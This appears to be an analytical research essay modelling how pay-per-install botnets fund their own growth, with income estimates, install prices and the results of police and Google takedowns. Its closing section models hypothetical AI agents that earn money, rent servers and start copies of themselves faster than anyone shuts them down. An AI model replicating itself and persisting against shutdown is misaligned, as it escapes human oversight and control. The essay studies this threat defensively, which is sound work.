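The average machine lasts 1/μ days and earns r/μ dollars. The operator spends sr/μ dollars of that on installs, so the reproduction number, which is the number of new machines each machine pays for, is sr/(pμ).

Suppose, using invented figures, that each machine earns one cent a day and lasts 30 days, the operator reinvests half the profit, and an install costs 10 cents. Each machine earns 30 cents in its lifetime, and the reinvested 15 cents buy 1.5 machines, so the reproduction number is 1.5 and the botnet doubles about every 42 days. If an install costs $1, the same 15 cents buy only 0.15 of a machine, and the botnet halves about every 24 days. Without reinvestment it would halve every 21 days, so reinvesting at that price slows the decline only slightly.

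The 10-cent botnet also has a small margin. It would stop growing if the price rose to 15 cents, or if the average infection lasted 20 days instead of 30. Nobody seems to have measured how long bought infections last, so that number is probably the least reliable part of any real calculation.

A botnet can also be profitable and still shrink. At 20 cents per install, a machine that earns 30 cents is worth buying, but an operator who reinvests only half of that would replace just three quarters of the machines lost. With full reinvestment, s equals one, and the botnet grows whenever a machine earns more than it costs. (The threshold is somewhat different for rented computers, because the payments continue for as long as the machine runs.)

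The purchase equation has no K, because the sellers find the victims and the operator's own machines don't have to. But the botnet in the example takes 42 days to double in size, compared with 8.5 seconds for Slammer.

When malware copies itself and also earns money to buy installs, its two reproduction numbers can be added together, at least while vulnerable machines are plentiful. A worm whose infections each cause 0.8 new ones would die out. If each infection also earned enough to buy 0.4 installs, the total would be 1.2 and the botnet would grow. This is one possible reason somebody kept buying installs of Palevo, which could already spread for free.

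Published work on botnet economics has tended to address other questions. For example, *Botnet economics and devising defence schemes from attackers own reward processes* (2013) models botnet owners as choosing the size that suits them best, given their operating costs and the price at which they can rent out bots. This is reasonable for an established operator who can afford any size, but less useful for someone who starts with a few hundred machines and has to earn the money for the rest.

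### Money from outside

An operator may also have money that the botnet did not earn, such as savings or the income from another business. If this adds F dollars a day, it buys F/p machines a day, and the equation becomes

dN/dt = F/p + (sr/p − μ)N

With outside money of F a day, a botnet below the threshold settles at F/(pμ − sr) machines instead of shrinking to nothing. In the example with installs at $1, $100 a day of outside money sustains about 3,500 machines. This buys 100 machines a day, which would sustain 3,000 with a 30-day lifetime, and reinvested income pays for the other 500.

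The 3,500 machines earn about $35 a day, and half of that goes back into installs, so the operator takes out less than $18 a day while putting in $100. This is a poor business, though someone who wanted the machines for spying might still think it worthwhile.

The same outside money supports a much larger botnet when the botnet is close to paying for itself. With the same price, lifetime and spending of $100 a day, a botnet with a reproduction number of 0.9 would settle at 30,000 machines. Above a reproduction number of 1, the botnet grows on its own, and outside money mainly gives it a faster start.

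Epidemiologists have studied the equivalent situation, in which infected people keep arriving from elsewhere. *Quantifying the spread of communicable diseases with immigration of infectious individuals* (2023) shows that a model with such arrivals has no disease-free equilibrium, so the usual way to calculate the reproduction number, which starts from that equilibrium, does not work. In the simulations in *The role of short-term immigration on disease dynamics* (2018), infected arrivals likewise made a disease endemic, or permanently present, in a mostly susceptible population.

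A botnet with a steady outside budget behaves much like a disease that is sustained by infected arrivals. Its size cannot stay at zero while somebody keeps buying machines, so its persistence does not show that it pays for itself. The comparison is imperfect because infected arrivals spread the disease by contact, whereas bought machines lead to further growth only through the money they earn.

### Rising prices and limited supply

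Above the threshold, the purchase equation gives endless exponential growth. No real market could supply enough installs to sustain this, and their price would probably rise well before the machines ran out.

Affiliates can choose whom they work for, so an operator who wants more installs may have to outbid others. Suppose an operator buys 10,000 installs a day at 10 cents each, for $1,000. To get 11,000, the operator has to pay 12 cents for every install, or $1,320 in total. The extra 1,000 installs therefore cost $320, or 32 cents each. If a machine earns 30 cents in its lifetime, the operator loses money on those extra installs, even though the advertised price is only 12 cents.

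*ZeroAccess*, a 2013 case study by the security company F-Secure, provides some evidence of this kind of competition. It reports that the operators of ZeroAccess, a large botnet that grew through affiliates, adjusted their commission rates to keep them attractive.

Even at a fixed price, a market that delivers Q installs a day can't sustain a botnet of more than Q/μ machines, where μ is the fraction of machines lost each day. At that size, the operator needs the entire supply to replace losses. Stevens reported that Installs Market averaged 69,031 installs a day in early 2010. That would sustain at most about 2.1 million machines if they lasted 30 days on average, or about 480,000 if they lasted a week.

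Starting from 1,000 machines, the illustrative 10-cent botnet would need about 14 months to reach 1.4 million, the size at which it could afford everything the site delivered. After that, more income would not make it grow any faster, and it would slowly approach 2.1 million.

A client who wanted only American machines would reach the limit much sooner. Installs Market offered 5,000 to 20,000 American installs a day, enough to sustain a botnet of 150,000 to 600,000 machines. PrivateLoader's rate of about 5,000 infections a day in early 2024 would also sustain about 150,000. A client could buy from several providers, but some of the installs would be on computers already in the botnet.

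Providers sell the same computer several times, so one client can buy every install on offer while others buy them too. This makes the supply limit less strict than it would be for ordinary goods.

### What have infected machines earned?

Published estimates of income per machine differ by a factor of thousands. The highest come from *Business Model of a Botnet* by Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis (2018), which compares four uses of botnets. Their estimates work out to about 3 cents of revenue per machine per day for flooding websites with traffic on behalf of customers (DDoS for hire), $1 for spam, $6 for click fraud and $21 for bank fraud. They used 9.35 cents as the cost of an install, the midpoint between prices of $7 and $180 per thousand, and assumed that the operator had to reinfect every machine each month.

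On these figures, the cost of installs hardly matters. Putman and colleagues found that set-up costs were at most 1.1 percent of monthly revenue in three of the four cases, with DDoS the exception. If spam brought in $1 per machine per day, an operator who reinvested half of the profit could, according to the purchase equation, turn 10,000 bots into a billion in less than three days. Either something other than money limited these botnets or the income figures are too high, and probably both.

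The click-fraud figure comes from an estimate that advertisers were losing $900,000 a day to ZeroAccess, which is at best an upper limit on what the operators received. It also divides those losses among 140,000 machines, although other estimates put the botnet at a million or more. The bank-fraud figure comes from thefts of $47 million over two and a half months, and an operator could hardly keep stealing at that rate from the same victims. The spam figure seems to count total sales of the advertised drugs, but the spammer would normally have received only a commission. Stone-Gross and colleagues report that SpamIt, a large affiliate programme for such drugs, paid 40 percent.

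The DDoS figure is more believable because it is based on a real service's monthly revenue. After payment fees and hosting, that revenue comes to about 2.5 cents per machine per day.

#### Mining

Income from cryptocurrency mining is easier to check, because anyone can look up payments in the currency's public records. A miner's computer performs calculations for the network, and the miner receives new coins in return. Huang (2017) traced the bitcoin income of several botnets in a dissertation chapter first published with colleagues in 2014. One botnet, BMControl, had about 16,000 machines online each day and earned around $46,000 in roughly a year, or 0.8 cents per machine per day.

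Huang estimated that a cheap infected machine cost between 0.2 and 1 cent and earned between 0.2 and 1 cent a day from mining. Huang's dissertation gives a break-even time of 1 to 25 days, but these ranges imply about five hours to five days. Either way, profit depends on how long the infection lasts. Huang had no reliable data on this, but thought, based on spikes in one botnet's activity, that the median might be around a week. A machine that cost 1 cent, earned 0.2 cents a day and lasted a week would return 1.4 cents, a profit of 0.4 cents. But an operator who reinvested only half of that 1.4 cents could not replace every machine lost.

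This income did not last. In 2012 and early 2013, an ordinary computer could mine more than 1 cent's worth of bitcoin a day, enough to pay for a cheap install. By November 2013, competition from specialized mining hardware had cut that to about 0.3 cents a day, even with bitcoin at $1,100. Symantec's *ZeroAccess Indepth* (2013) gives an even lower figure of about 0.1 cents a day, based on an older office computer that its researchers infected. They calculated that it would mine 41 cents' worth in a year with bitcoin at $131.

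The Register (2014) reported a similar estimate for a hypothetical botnet of 10,000 devices, which would make a profit of $11,000.00 without mining and $11,007.61 with it. The extra $7.61 would not buy many installs. Huang called mining "absolutely profitable" if it pays for a botnet on its own, and "marginally profitable" if it only adds to the income of a botnet that exists for another reason. Huang thought large botnets could still expect mining to be at least marginally profitable by late 2013.

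Mining paid better again with newer currencies. The Smominru botnet mined Monero, and Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reported more than 526,000 infected Windows machines, most of them probably servers. According to Computer Weekly, the botnet could mine about $8,500 worth of Monero a day, or about 1.6 cents per machine.

Smominru's operators did not need to buy installs because the botnet spread by attacking other machines through security flaws. Akamai reported 4,700 new infections a day during one August. At 10 cents each, that many installs would have cost $470 a day, a small part of the botnet's earnings when Proofpoint measured them. The operators could probably have afforded to buy this growth.

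#### Spam, clicks and proxies

Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that Cutwail's operators had made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million from spam services in a little over a year. About 121,000 machines were online each day, so this is roughly 3 to 8 cents per machine per day. The researchers call it profit, but it may be closer to revenue, because the lower figure is the price of the 517 billion messages in the servers' records at the forum's advertised rate of $10,000 a month for 100 million messages a day.

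Cutwail could have paid for replacement bots in Asia even if it had lost half of its machines every day, the worst rate that spammers reported. The average machine would then have lasted about a day and a half and earned at least 4 cents. On the same forum, an install cost about 1.3 cents in Asia and 12.5 cents in the United States, so 4 cents would have bought about three replacements in Asia but only a third of one in the United States. India had the largest share of Cutwail's bots, 38 percent, and the researchers suggested that the low price may have been the reason. They also found that a bot's location did not affect its ability to send spam.

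Most estimates of the ZeroAccess operators' income are around $100,000 a day. SecurityWeek reported in 2012 that the security company Sophos had counted more than nine million installs and over a million active machines. Sophos thought the botnet could earn more than $100,000 a day at full capacity. Wyke (2013), in slides for Sophos, put click fraud alone at between $90,000 and $200,000 a day. This is between 5 and 20 cents per machine per day, depending on whether there were one million machines or the 1.9 million that Symantec counted in 2013.

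Symantec's own estimate, tens of millions of dollars a year, is probably somewhat lower. Its test machines each made about 1,000 false clicks a day, and it noted that a click might pay a penny or a fraction of one. At a penny per click, 1.9 million machines would have brought in $19 million a day, so Symantec must have assumed that most clicks paid far less or nothing at all.

The most recent large figure comes from 911 S5, a service that let customers send their internet traffic through other people's computers. JURIST's *US Department of Justice dismantles massive botnet in major cybercrime crackdown* (2024) reports that US prosecutors allege its operator, YunHe Wang, received $99 million from selling this access between 2018 and July 2022, or about $59,000 a day. Fortune (2024) calls the sum profits, but it seems to be what customers paid. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2022 that the service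 was selling access to "hundreds of thousands" of computers daily. If that means between 200,000 and 500,000, the service took in between 12 and 30 cents a day per computer.

Another check is to divide the $99 million by the 19 million internet addresses that investigators linked to the botnet, which gives about $5 per address. The figure per computer could be higher or lower, because several computers can share an address (SiliconANGLE, 2024) and a single computer can have many addresses over the years. Still, $5 is well above the $1 that the provider ruzki charged for an American install in 2022.

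#### Comparing the estimates with the threshold

The table applies the purchase model to these incomes, assuming that machines last 30 days and that the operator reinvests half of the income. The two prices come from the illustrative example and are reasonably close to what ruzki charged in 2022 for a worldwide mix (7 cents) and for American computers ($1). Most of the incomes are before running costs, so the reproduction numbers are probably too high.

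| Botnet and use | Income per machine per day | Reproduction number at $0.10 per install | Reproduction number at $1 per install | Source of income data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess, bitcoin mining | 0.1 cents | 0.2 | 0.02 | Symantec |
| BMControl, bitcoin mining | 0.8 cents | 1.2 | 0.1 | Huang |
| Smominru, Monero mining | 1.6 cents | 2.4 | 0.2 | Proofpoint, Computer Weekly |
| DDoS for hire | 2.5 cents | 3.8 | 0.4 | Putman and colleagues |
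| Cutwail, spam | 3–8 cents | 5–12 | 0.5–1.2 | Stone-Gross and colleagues |
| ZeroAccess, click fraud | 5–20 cents | 7–30 | 0.7–3 | Wyke |
| 911 S5, proxies | 12–30 cents | 18–44 | 1.8–4.4 | JURIST, KrebsOnSecurity |

At 10 cents an install, every business except ZeroAccess's mining could have paid for its own growth, but at $1, only the proxy service clearly could. If machines stayed infected for only a week, none of the three mining botnets nor the DDoS service could have paid for its own growth, even at 10 cents.

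These botnets can't have grown as fast as the large numbers in the table imply. With a reproduction number of 7, ZeroAccess would have doubled every three or four days, but it grew from a little over a million machines in August 2012 to about 1.9 million in 2013. Its operators must have kept most of the money, been unable to find more machines at the price, or seen little benefit in having more bots click on the same advertisements. The threshold is therefore of little use for estimating the size of a botnet this profitable.

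### Selling what a machine contains

An infostealer may earn its operator money only once, when somebody buys the stolen data. The model still works if this single payment replaces the daily income. If the data from one machine sells for V dollars, the reproduction number is sV/p, and the machine has to stay infected only until the infostealer finishes copying the data.

Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, collected asking prices from Genesis Market, a site that sold access to victims' online accounts until the FBI seized it in 2023. Between April 2019 and May 2022, they recorded about half a million victims for sale at a median price of $5, and 91 percent cost between $1 and $20. They also matched some of these victims to data that infostealers had collected, so at least some of the market's supply came from infostealer infections.

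A $5 sale would pay for five American installs at ruzki's price, or about 70 from its worldwide mix. But $5 was the asking price, and it is unclear how many victims' data sold or what commission the market took. If data from one victim in ten sold at that price and the operator reinvested half the proceeds, the reproduction number would be about 3.6 for the worldwide mix and 0.25 for American machines. CloudSEK's estimate for the Pakistani network used a resale price of 47 cents. At that price, the proceeds would not pay for American installs even if the data from every machine sold.

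Nurmi and colleagues found that a victim's country had no effect on the price of their stolen data. Sellers charged about 5 cents more for each online service the data covered. An operator who supplied this market would therefore have had good reason to buy installs wherever they were cheapest, unless victims there used far fewer services. Fake antivirus software, by contrast, sold mainly in rich countries.

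The number of buyers can also limit growth. Nurmi and colleagues cite an estimate that one Russian market sold up to 700 victims' profiles a day, for up to $4,000 in total. PrivateLoader was infecting several times that many computers a day in 2023. Other markets were larger, and one sold almost 4.4 million units of victim data between January 2021 and March 2022, or roughly 9,600 a day. But stolen access loses value as it ages, so an operator who has more than the market will buy can't just wait for more buyers. In the model, V would fall as the operator bought more installs.

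### Has any operator reinvested profits in installs?

Nobody seems to have published a botnet operator's accounts showing that income from the botnet was spent on more installs. Putman and colleagues write that clients usually raise the money for installs by selling botnet services, which is the process in the model, but they don't give an example. There is good evidence that the operators of a few large botnets both earned money from them and bought installs, and it is hard to see where else the money for the installs would have come from.

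ZeroAccess is probably the strongest case. Its operators offered affiliates $500 per thousand installs in the United States, and some affiliates posted screenshots of their payments on forums. According to F-Secure, the operators could afford such rates because the bots brought in even more. Even at the American rate, all nine million installs that Sophos counted would have cost $4.5 million, or about 45 days of income at full capacity. The real bill was presumably much lower, since installs in other countries cost less.

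Sales of the malware itself may have provided some of the early money for ZeroAccess. Symantec describes forum posts from 2011, believed to be for ZeroAccess, that offered the malware for $60,000, or up to $120,000 a year for a version with more features. A few such sales would have paid for many installs before the botnet earned anything from clicks.

911 S5 both earned money and bought installs for longer. KrebsOnSecurity found that the service had a long history of buying installs through pay-per-install schemes, while claiming that its network consisted entirely of volunteers. The US Department of Justice also alleges that Wang spread the malware partly through pay-per-install services, which bundled it with pirated software, and partly through standalone VPN programs that he operated. It is unclear how many of the machines he bought. 911 had also run some of the pay-per-install schemes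 itself, so part of its growth may have cost less than the market price.

Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that Cutwail's operators spent between $1,500 and $15,000 "on a recurring basis" to grow and maintain the botnet. This range appears to be the cost of buying 121,000 machines once, at Asian prices for the low figure and American prices for the high one. The researchers do not say how often the operators had to buy that many. They calculated the estimate from forum prices, so it can't show what share of their income the operators reinvested.

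The clearest record of a botnet's income reaching its distributors comes from FeodalCash, a bitcoin-mining operation whose internal data leaked in 2013. It paid affiliates a share of whatever their machines mined instead of a fixed price per install. The operators therefore needed no money up front to grow, and the affiliates bore the risk that a machine would earn too little. Huang found that FeodalCash had earned about $16,000 by November 2013, and it had 238 active affiliates at the time of the leak. Even if the operators had kept nothing, the affiliates would have received an average of about $67 each.

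## What disrupts these markets, and how quickly do they recover?

Patching reduces the number of machines a worm can infect, but it does much less against bought infections, which don't depend on a single flaw. To stop a botnet whose earnings pay for new installs, defenders have to interfere with the trade by making installs more expensive, cleaning infected machines sooner, reducing what each machine earns, or blocking the payments.

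Police and companies have tried to disrupt these markets in several ways. When YouTube closed the eleven channels that led gamers to CL-CRI-1171's loader, it removed a source of victims, which should make installs more expensive to supply. Police shortened infections in 2024 by remotely uninstalling SmokeLoader. The FBI seized Genesis Market, which left infostealer operators with one fewer place to sell stolen logins. Police have also shut down cryptocurrency exchanges that handled criminals' money.

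Halving how long infections last has the same effect on a botnet's growth as doubling the price of an install. Neither would be enough to stop a very profitable botnet from growing. At 10 cents an install, each machine in the Cutwail botnet could have earned enough to buy at least five replacements, so defenders would have had to raise the price at least fivefold.

### Why arrests might matter more than servers

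Caballero and colleagues thought that cleaning up a botnet would achieve little by itself. Even if defenders removed the malware from every machine, the owner could buy more installs from a pay-per-install provider. At the client prices the researchers found in 2011, 100,000 new machines would have cost between $10,000 and $18,000 in the United States, and less than $1,000 in the cheapest regions.

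They concluded that providers were better targets than individual botnets. Several malware operators used the same provider, and there seemed to be far fewer providers than malware families, so closing one provider could hurt many clients. But they expected that a closed service would be easy to recreate elsewhere, because all the parts of the business were for sale. They therefore wanted investigators to concentrate on identifying and arresting the people who ran the services.

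A provider depends little on any one web address. The researchers found that GoldInstall's server gave out 41 download addresses in August 2010, which kept working for 36 days on average, though one lasted only 14 hours. Defenders who block addresses therefore have to keep finding new ones. The researchers had more success recognizing malware by the content of its traffic, which changed less often.

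The argument that botnets can recover by buying more installs is strongest on the cost of replacing infected machines. But a botnet's owner can also lose control servers, customers, savings and freedom, which buying installs doesn't replace.

### Botnets after the takedowns of 2008–2011

In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that housed the control servers of several large spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half but returned to its earlier level about four months later. Rustock was one of the botnets that survived.

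Microsoft ended the Rustock botnet in March 2011 by seizing its control servers under a court order. Rustock's operators had been getting installs from LoaderAdv every day in August 2010. They knew where to buy replacement machines and could probably have afforded them, so price is unlikely to have stopped them from rebuilding.

Kelihos, a spam botnet whose operator ran his own pay-per-install service, is evidence that arrests matter. Microsoft and several security companies took down versions of it in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and a new version appeared each time. It ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested the operator. The FBI took control of the infected machines at the same time, so the arrest may not be the only reason it ended.

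### Google's lawsuits

Google has sued both botnet operators and malware distributors. In December 2021 it sued the operators of Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers that spread partly through pay-per-install. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* reports that the company also removed around 63 million Google Docs that had distributed the malware and closed 1,183 Google accounts and 870 advertising accounts. Hosting companies helped take down servers.

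Glupteba was spreading again within about six months. Security Affairs reported that researchers at Nozomi Networks had found a new campaign that began in June 2022 and a surge in infections worldwide. Google won its case later that year, as it announced in *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*, but PrivateLoader and other loaders were still spreading Glupteba in 2023. This is close to what Caballero and colleagues had predicted, since the operators remained free and could still get installs.

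#### CryptBot's distributors

Google next sued several of the main distributors of CryptBot, an infostealer that had infected about 670,000 computers in a year, according to *Continuing our work to hold cybercriminal ecosystems accountable* (Trinh and Bureau, 2023). Google believed the distributors were based in Pakistan and were paid to spread the malware inside altered copies of programs such as Google Earth Pro. According to Sophos, Google alleged that the defendants also ran pay-per-install services.

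A federal court in New York unsealed the case in April 2023 and let Google take down current and future domains linked to CryptBot's distribution. Google later asked for a permanent ban in its proposed *Final Default Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction*. A court can grant a default judgment when defendants do not contest a case. Such a judgment may help Google remove more domains but does not send anyone to prison.

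Infections then seem to have fallen sharply. Intrinsec's *CryptBot* cites the security company Prodaft's count of 40,581 infections in 2023, 94 percent below Google's figure for the year before the lawsuit.

The lawsuit probably doesn't explain all of that fall. At the rate Google reported, CryptBot would have infected 40,581 computers by about 22 January 2023, three months before the court unsealed the case. Either infections had already dropped sharply or the two companies were counting different things. Different counting methods seem likely, because Prodaft had also estimated that CryptBot infected 17 million devices over five years, an average of 3.4 million a year, about five times Google's figure. The 40,581 figure may also cover only part of 2023.

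CryptBot continued to spread after the court order. Intrinsec found new domains for controlling and distributing it that were registered in September 2024, about 17 months after the order. PrivateLoader was still installing it, but 360Installer, another pay-per-install service that had installed it, had closed.

It is harder to tell whether fewer people lost their passwords. Infostealers infected nearly 10 million devices in 2023, according to Kaspersky. SecurityBrief New Zealand, covering the same research, reported that the number of log files, the packages of stolen data that criminals trade, fell 9 percent from 2022.

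CryptBot's 670,000 infections a year would have been only about 7 percent of those 10 million. Even if the lawsuit had eliminated CryptBot and nothing had replaced it, the drop in the total would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. Distributors do seem to have replaced it, at least in part. Intrinsec found that some of CryptBot's domains gave Lumma, a competing infostealer, to visitors who came from certain websites. A distributor who can attract people looking for pirated software can switch the malware they download without losing the audience.

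### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is an international police campaign against loaders, infostealers and other malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. It began in May 2024, and police have since gone after new targets several times. The figures below for servers, domains and arrests in the first phase come from Fortune (2024). The rest come from two pages of police announcements by Operation Endgame, *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* and *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*.

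| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Action against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | SmokeLoader and other loaders | over 100 | over 2,000 | 4 arrests, 8 summonses |
| April 2025 | Customers of SmokeLoader's pay-per-install service | not given | not given | 5 detentions |
| May 2025 | New variants and successor groups | about 300 | 650 | arrest warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | not given | 1 arrest |
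| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | none mentioned |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | none mentioned |

The number of servers or domains is a poor guide to how many infections a phase prevented. Gootloader accounted for 218 of the 257 domains in November 2026, but the US Department of Justice attributes a minimum of about 25,000 infected computers to it since 2018 (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). In early 2024, PrivateLoader was infecting about that many computers every five days.

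#### SmokeLoader

SmokeLoader has a built-in command that removes it from a computer. In May 2024, police took over its control servers and sent that command to infected machines, as Zscaler's *Operation Endgame* (2024) explains. They removed more than 50,000 infections and seized more than 1,000 control domains, according to Security Boulevard's *SmokeBuster* (2024).

The command deletes SmokeLoader's own files and plug-ins. It would presumably have left other malware in place, so customers could have kept using any infostealer or spam bot they had already installed.

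SmokeLoader's users could have bought 50,000 new installs for $3,500 at ruzki's 2022 price for a worldwide mix, and a provider as large as PrivateLoader could have supplied them in about ten days. If they had lost only infected machines, they could have recovered within weeks.

SmokeLoader seems to have taken months to recover from the May 2024 takedown. Zscaler's *SmokeLoader Rises From the Ashes* (2025) describes reduced activity afterward but gives no infection counts. By October 2024, several groups were using SmokeLoader on new servers. A new version appeared in early 2025, and SmokeLoader's author advertised another on a criminal forum that July.

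The 2025 versions of SmokeLoader may stay on computers longer because its author fixed a bug. Older versions loaded another copy of the malware into memory every ten minutes, which gradually slowed the machine down. An owner whose computer runs normally has less reason to look for malware, so the fix could offset some of what police gained by removing infections.

The return of SmokeLoader doesn't mean that Superstar's pay-per-install service returned. SmokeLoader is a kit sold to different criminals, and leaked copies of its server software have made it available to more, so police could have closed Superstar's business permanently while other people kept using it.

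#### The customers

Police seized Superstar's customer database in May 2024 and used it the following spring to find the people who had bought access to infected machines. SecurityWeek's *Europol Targets Customers of Smokeloader Pay-Per-Install Botnet* reports that agencies in the United States and six other countries took part. Some customers faced arrest or house searches, while officers visited others for a "knock and talk".

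A large client base is one of a provider's strengths, but it also makes this approach possible, because the provider needs records of who paid for what. Clients cannot check how long it keeps those records or how well it protects them, so the five detentions may also worry clients of other services. Europol has not published a measure of whether those clients bought fewer installs afterwards.

Arresting clients should also make installs cheaper for the remaining buyers by reducing demand, whereas arresting affiliates should make installs scarcer and more expensive. After other clients were arrested, a botnet operator who was still free might be able to expand for less money. Frightening clients would still be worthwhile if it reduced the total number of installs they bought.

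#### Later phases

Police acknowledged in May 2025 that some of their targets were successors to groups from the year before. Another target, the banking trojan DanaBot, came back with new servers after almost six months, according to TechRadar's *DanaBot malware returns with a vengeance, targeting Windows devices*.

Glupteba, SmokeLoader and DanaBot were all active again within about half a year. This timing reflects when researchers noticed new activity, so the operators may have started rebuilding earlier, and their botnets may have been much smaller than before. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of how long a takedown keeps a well-known malware brand quiet if its developers stay free, but three cases are too few to make the estimate reliable.

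In June 2026, police and Microsoft tried to make recovery harder by attacking Amadey, a loader, together with StealC, an infostealer that criminals often use with it. Microsoft had linked the two to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’* explains that the action used American racketeering law to treat both as part of a single conspiracy.

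Five months later, police dismantled another 102 StealC servers. Some may have escaped the June action and others may have been new, but StealC still had a substantial network. Amadey was not among the targets in November, which could mean that it had not recovered or only that police had other priorities.

### Closing the routes to victims

YouTube's removal of the CL-CRI-1171 channels probably disrupted the operation more than losing a few domains would have, because a new audience takes time to build, while the operation already rotated through more than 200 hostnames. One download site in the April infections was on a domain only 39 days old.

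YouTube could not stop the operation from also reaching victims through search engines. Dudas does not report whether infections fell after the removals. If affiliates ran the channels, the provider may have lost only some of its suppliers, and the affiliates could start again under other names.

Cleaning up hacked websites has a similar limitation. SocGholish infected computers through fake browser updates on legitimate sites, and police cleaned 14,971 of those sites in June 2026. The police also said that login details for 1.4 million WordPress sites had leaked. The number of cleaned sites is about 1 percent of that, so criminals would have many others to try unless owners changed their passwords.

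Browser warnings reach people just before they download a program, and they don't require an arrest or a court order. If three out of four people turn back when they see a warning, the distributor needs four times as many visitors for each install, and an affiliate who pays for visitors has four times the cost per install. A warning can also protect people from a new brand as soon as the browser recognizes the file or website.

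Google's Safe Browsing warned 3.5 million people about files connected with Glupteba, though some may have ignored the warning. In 2015, it also displayed tens of millions of warnings a week about commercial bundles, but the networks that Thomas and colleagues monitored kept operating throughout the year of the study. The warnings may still have kept that market smaller than it would otherwise have been.

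A criminal service can weaken this defence by checking its visitors, as CL-CRI-1171 did. A company that uses automated scanners to decide which pages need a warning may then never see the malware.

### Blocking the money

Many affiliates receive their pay through ordinary financial companies, as those in the Pakistani network did through Payoneer. Such a company could interrupt payments to thousands of affiliates at once, without tracking down their websites. Affiliates might switch to Bitcoin, but they would then need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money.

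Operation Endgame has also targeted this step. Police took down several cryptocurrency exchanges that had handled criminal payments, including ransomware proceeds. By May 2025 they had seized €21.2 million in total. In June 2026 they announced they had "seized" a further €41 million in cryptocurrency, but the detailed statement describes it as identified, flagged and therefore restricted from use. The owners may have trouble spending that money even if police do not yet hold it.

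These sums are large compared with the cost of installs. At $1 per install, even the €3.5 million seized in May 2025 would have paid to infect more than three million American computers. Much of the money presumably came from ransomware and other crimes, and its owners may not have planned to spend it on growth. Seizing it would slow a botnet only if the operator had no other savings or income.

A rise in the price of installs would be the most direct sign that efforts to disrupt these markets were working. Ruzki's price list dates from 2022, before the CryptBot lawsuit and Operation Endgame, so it can't show whether either made installs more expensive.

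### Has the whole trade shrunk?

Counts of botnet control servers give a rough idea of activity across many brands. Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spam and malware, found an average of 2,813 a month in the second quarter of 2023, 2,351 in the third and 2,725 in the fourth, so most of the dip was gone within one quarter. The number fell by 6 percent in the first half of 2024, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024). These counts are weak evidence about pay-per-install because Operation Endgame began only a month before that period ended and the counts include botnets whose operators never bought installs.

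The trade seems to have adapted, judging by individual services. CL-CRI-1171 had been running for at least two years when Unit 42 described it in September 2026, so it operated through most of Operation Endgame. CastleRAT became known only in 2025, after the first takedowns, but had at least 120 servers by November 2026. We can't tell from either case how much larger the trade would have been without police action.

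One recent takedown targeted a provider that would be unusually hard to replace. In late October 2026, Google and its partners disabled a backdoor in more than 1.3 million TV set-top boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes the backdoor to the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, and accuses the company of selling criminals access to the devices. Google calls these buyers "affiliates", but in pay-per-install terms they were clients, because they paid to have their malware installed.

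A website that sells installs can reopen under another name, but a new supplier of this kind would have to get more than a million boxes into people's homes. The clients can recover more easily because they had other ways to spread their malware. Google therefore also acted against their control domains, and it expects this to cut them off from at least 10 million other devices. In early December, about five weeks after the takedown, it was too soon to tell whether the clients would rebuild by buying more installs.

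## How well do these markets model AI agents that pay for their own copies?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account and a payment card, so it can work through a long task without a person directing each step. Suppose an agent earned more than it cost to run and used the difference to rent another computer and start a copy of itself there. The copy could then do the same. Like a botnet that grows by buying installs, this population could grow without finding vulnerable machines itself. Its growth would depend on how much each copy earned, how much computing cost and how long copies lasted.

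In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how AI agents could come to pay for their own copies. Today's agents run on accounts that a person pays for and can cut off. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its running costs, including the cost of failed attempts. It becomes persistent when it can start new copies faster than anyone shuts them down. The most independent agents they describe could also change their own code and methods as markets and platform rules changed. They consider such agents a near-term possibility and mention that botnets also looked marginal at first but had lasting effects.

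### Renting instead of buying

The purchase model for botnets fits these agents once it includes the cost of running each copy. A client pays once for an install and the victim then pays for the electricity and the internet connection, but an agent has to keep paying for a rented computer as long as the copy runs.

Suppose there are N copies, each of which earns r dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, including the server and the use of the AI model. Each copy then has r − c dollars left over. If the copies spend a share s of this on expansion, and starting a new copy costs k dollars, they start s(r − c)N/k copies a day. They also lose μN copies a day, where μ is the share that fail or get shut down. Dividing by N gives

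growth rate = s(r − c)/k − μ

Suppose each copy earns $30 a day, costs $24 a day to run and lasts 30 days on average. A new copy costs $60 to set up, and the copies reinvest their entire surplus. Each copy's $6 daily surplus pays for a tenth of a new copy, while one copy in 30 disappears each day. The population therefore grows by 6.7 percent a day and doubles in about 10 days. The average copy pays for three others over its lifetime, so the reproduction number is 3.

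The table shows what happens if only the income changes.

| Income per copy per day | Surplus | Growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $6 | +6.7% | doubles in about 10 days |
| $27 | $3 | +1.7% | doubles in about 42 days |
| $26 | $2 | 0 | stays the same size |
| $25 | $1 | −1.7% | halves in about 42 days |
| $24 | $0 | −3.3% | halves in about 21 days |

The population of rented copies stops growing if income falls by 13 percent, from $30 to $26. A botnet with the same reproduction number of 3 could lose two thirds of its income before it stopped growing, because it pays no rent. Rented copies are just as sensitive to falling costs. If running costs fell by 10 percent, the population would double in 6.5 days instead of 10.

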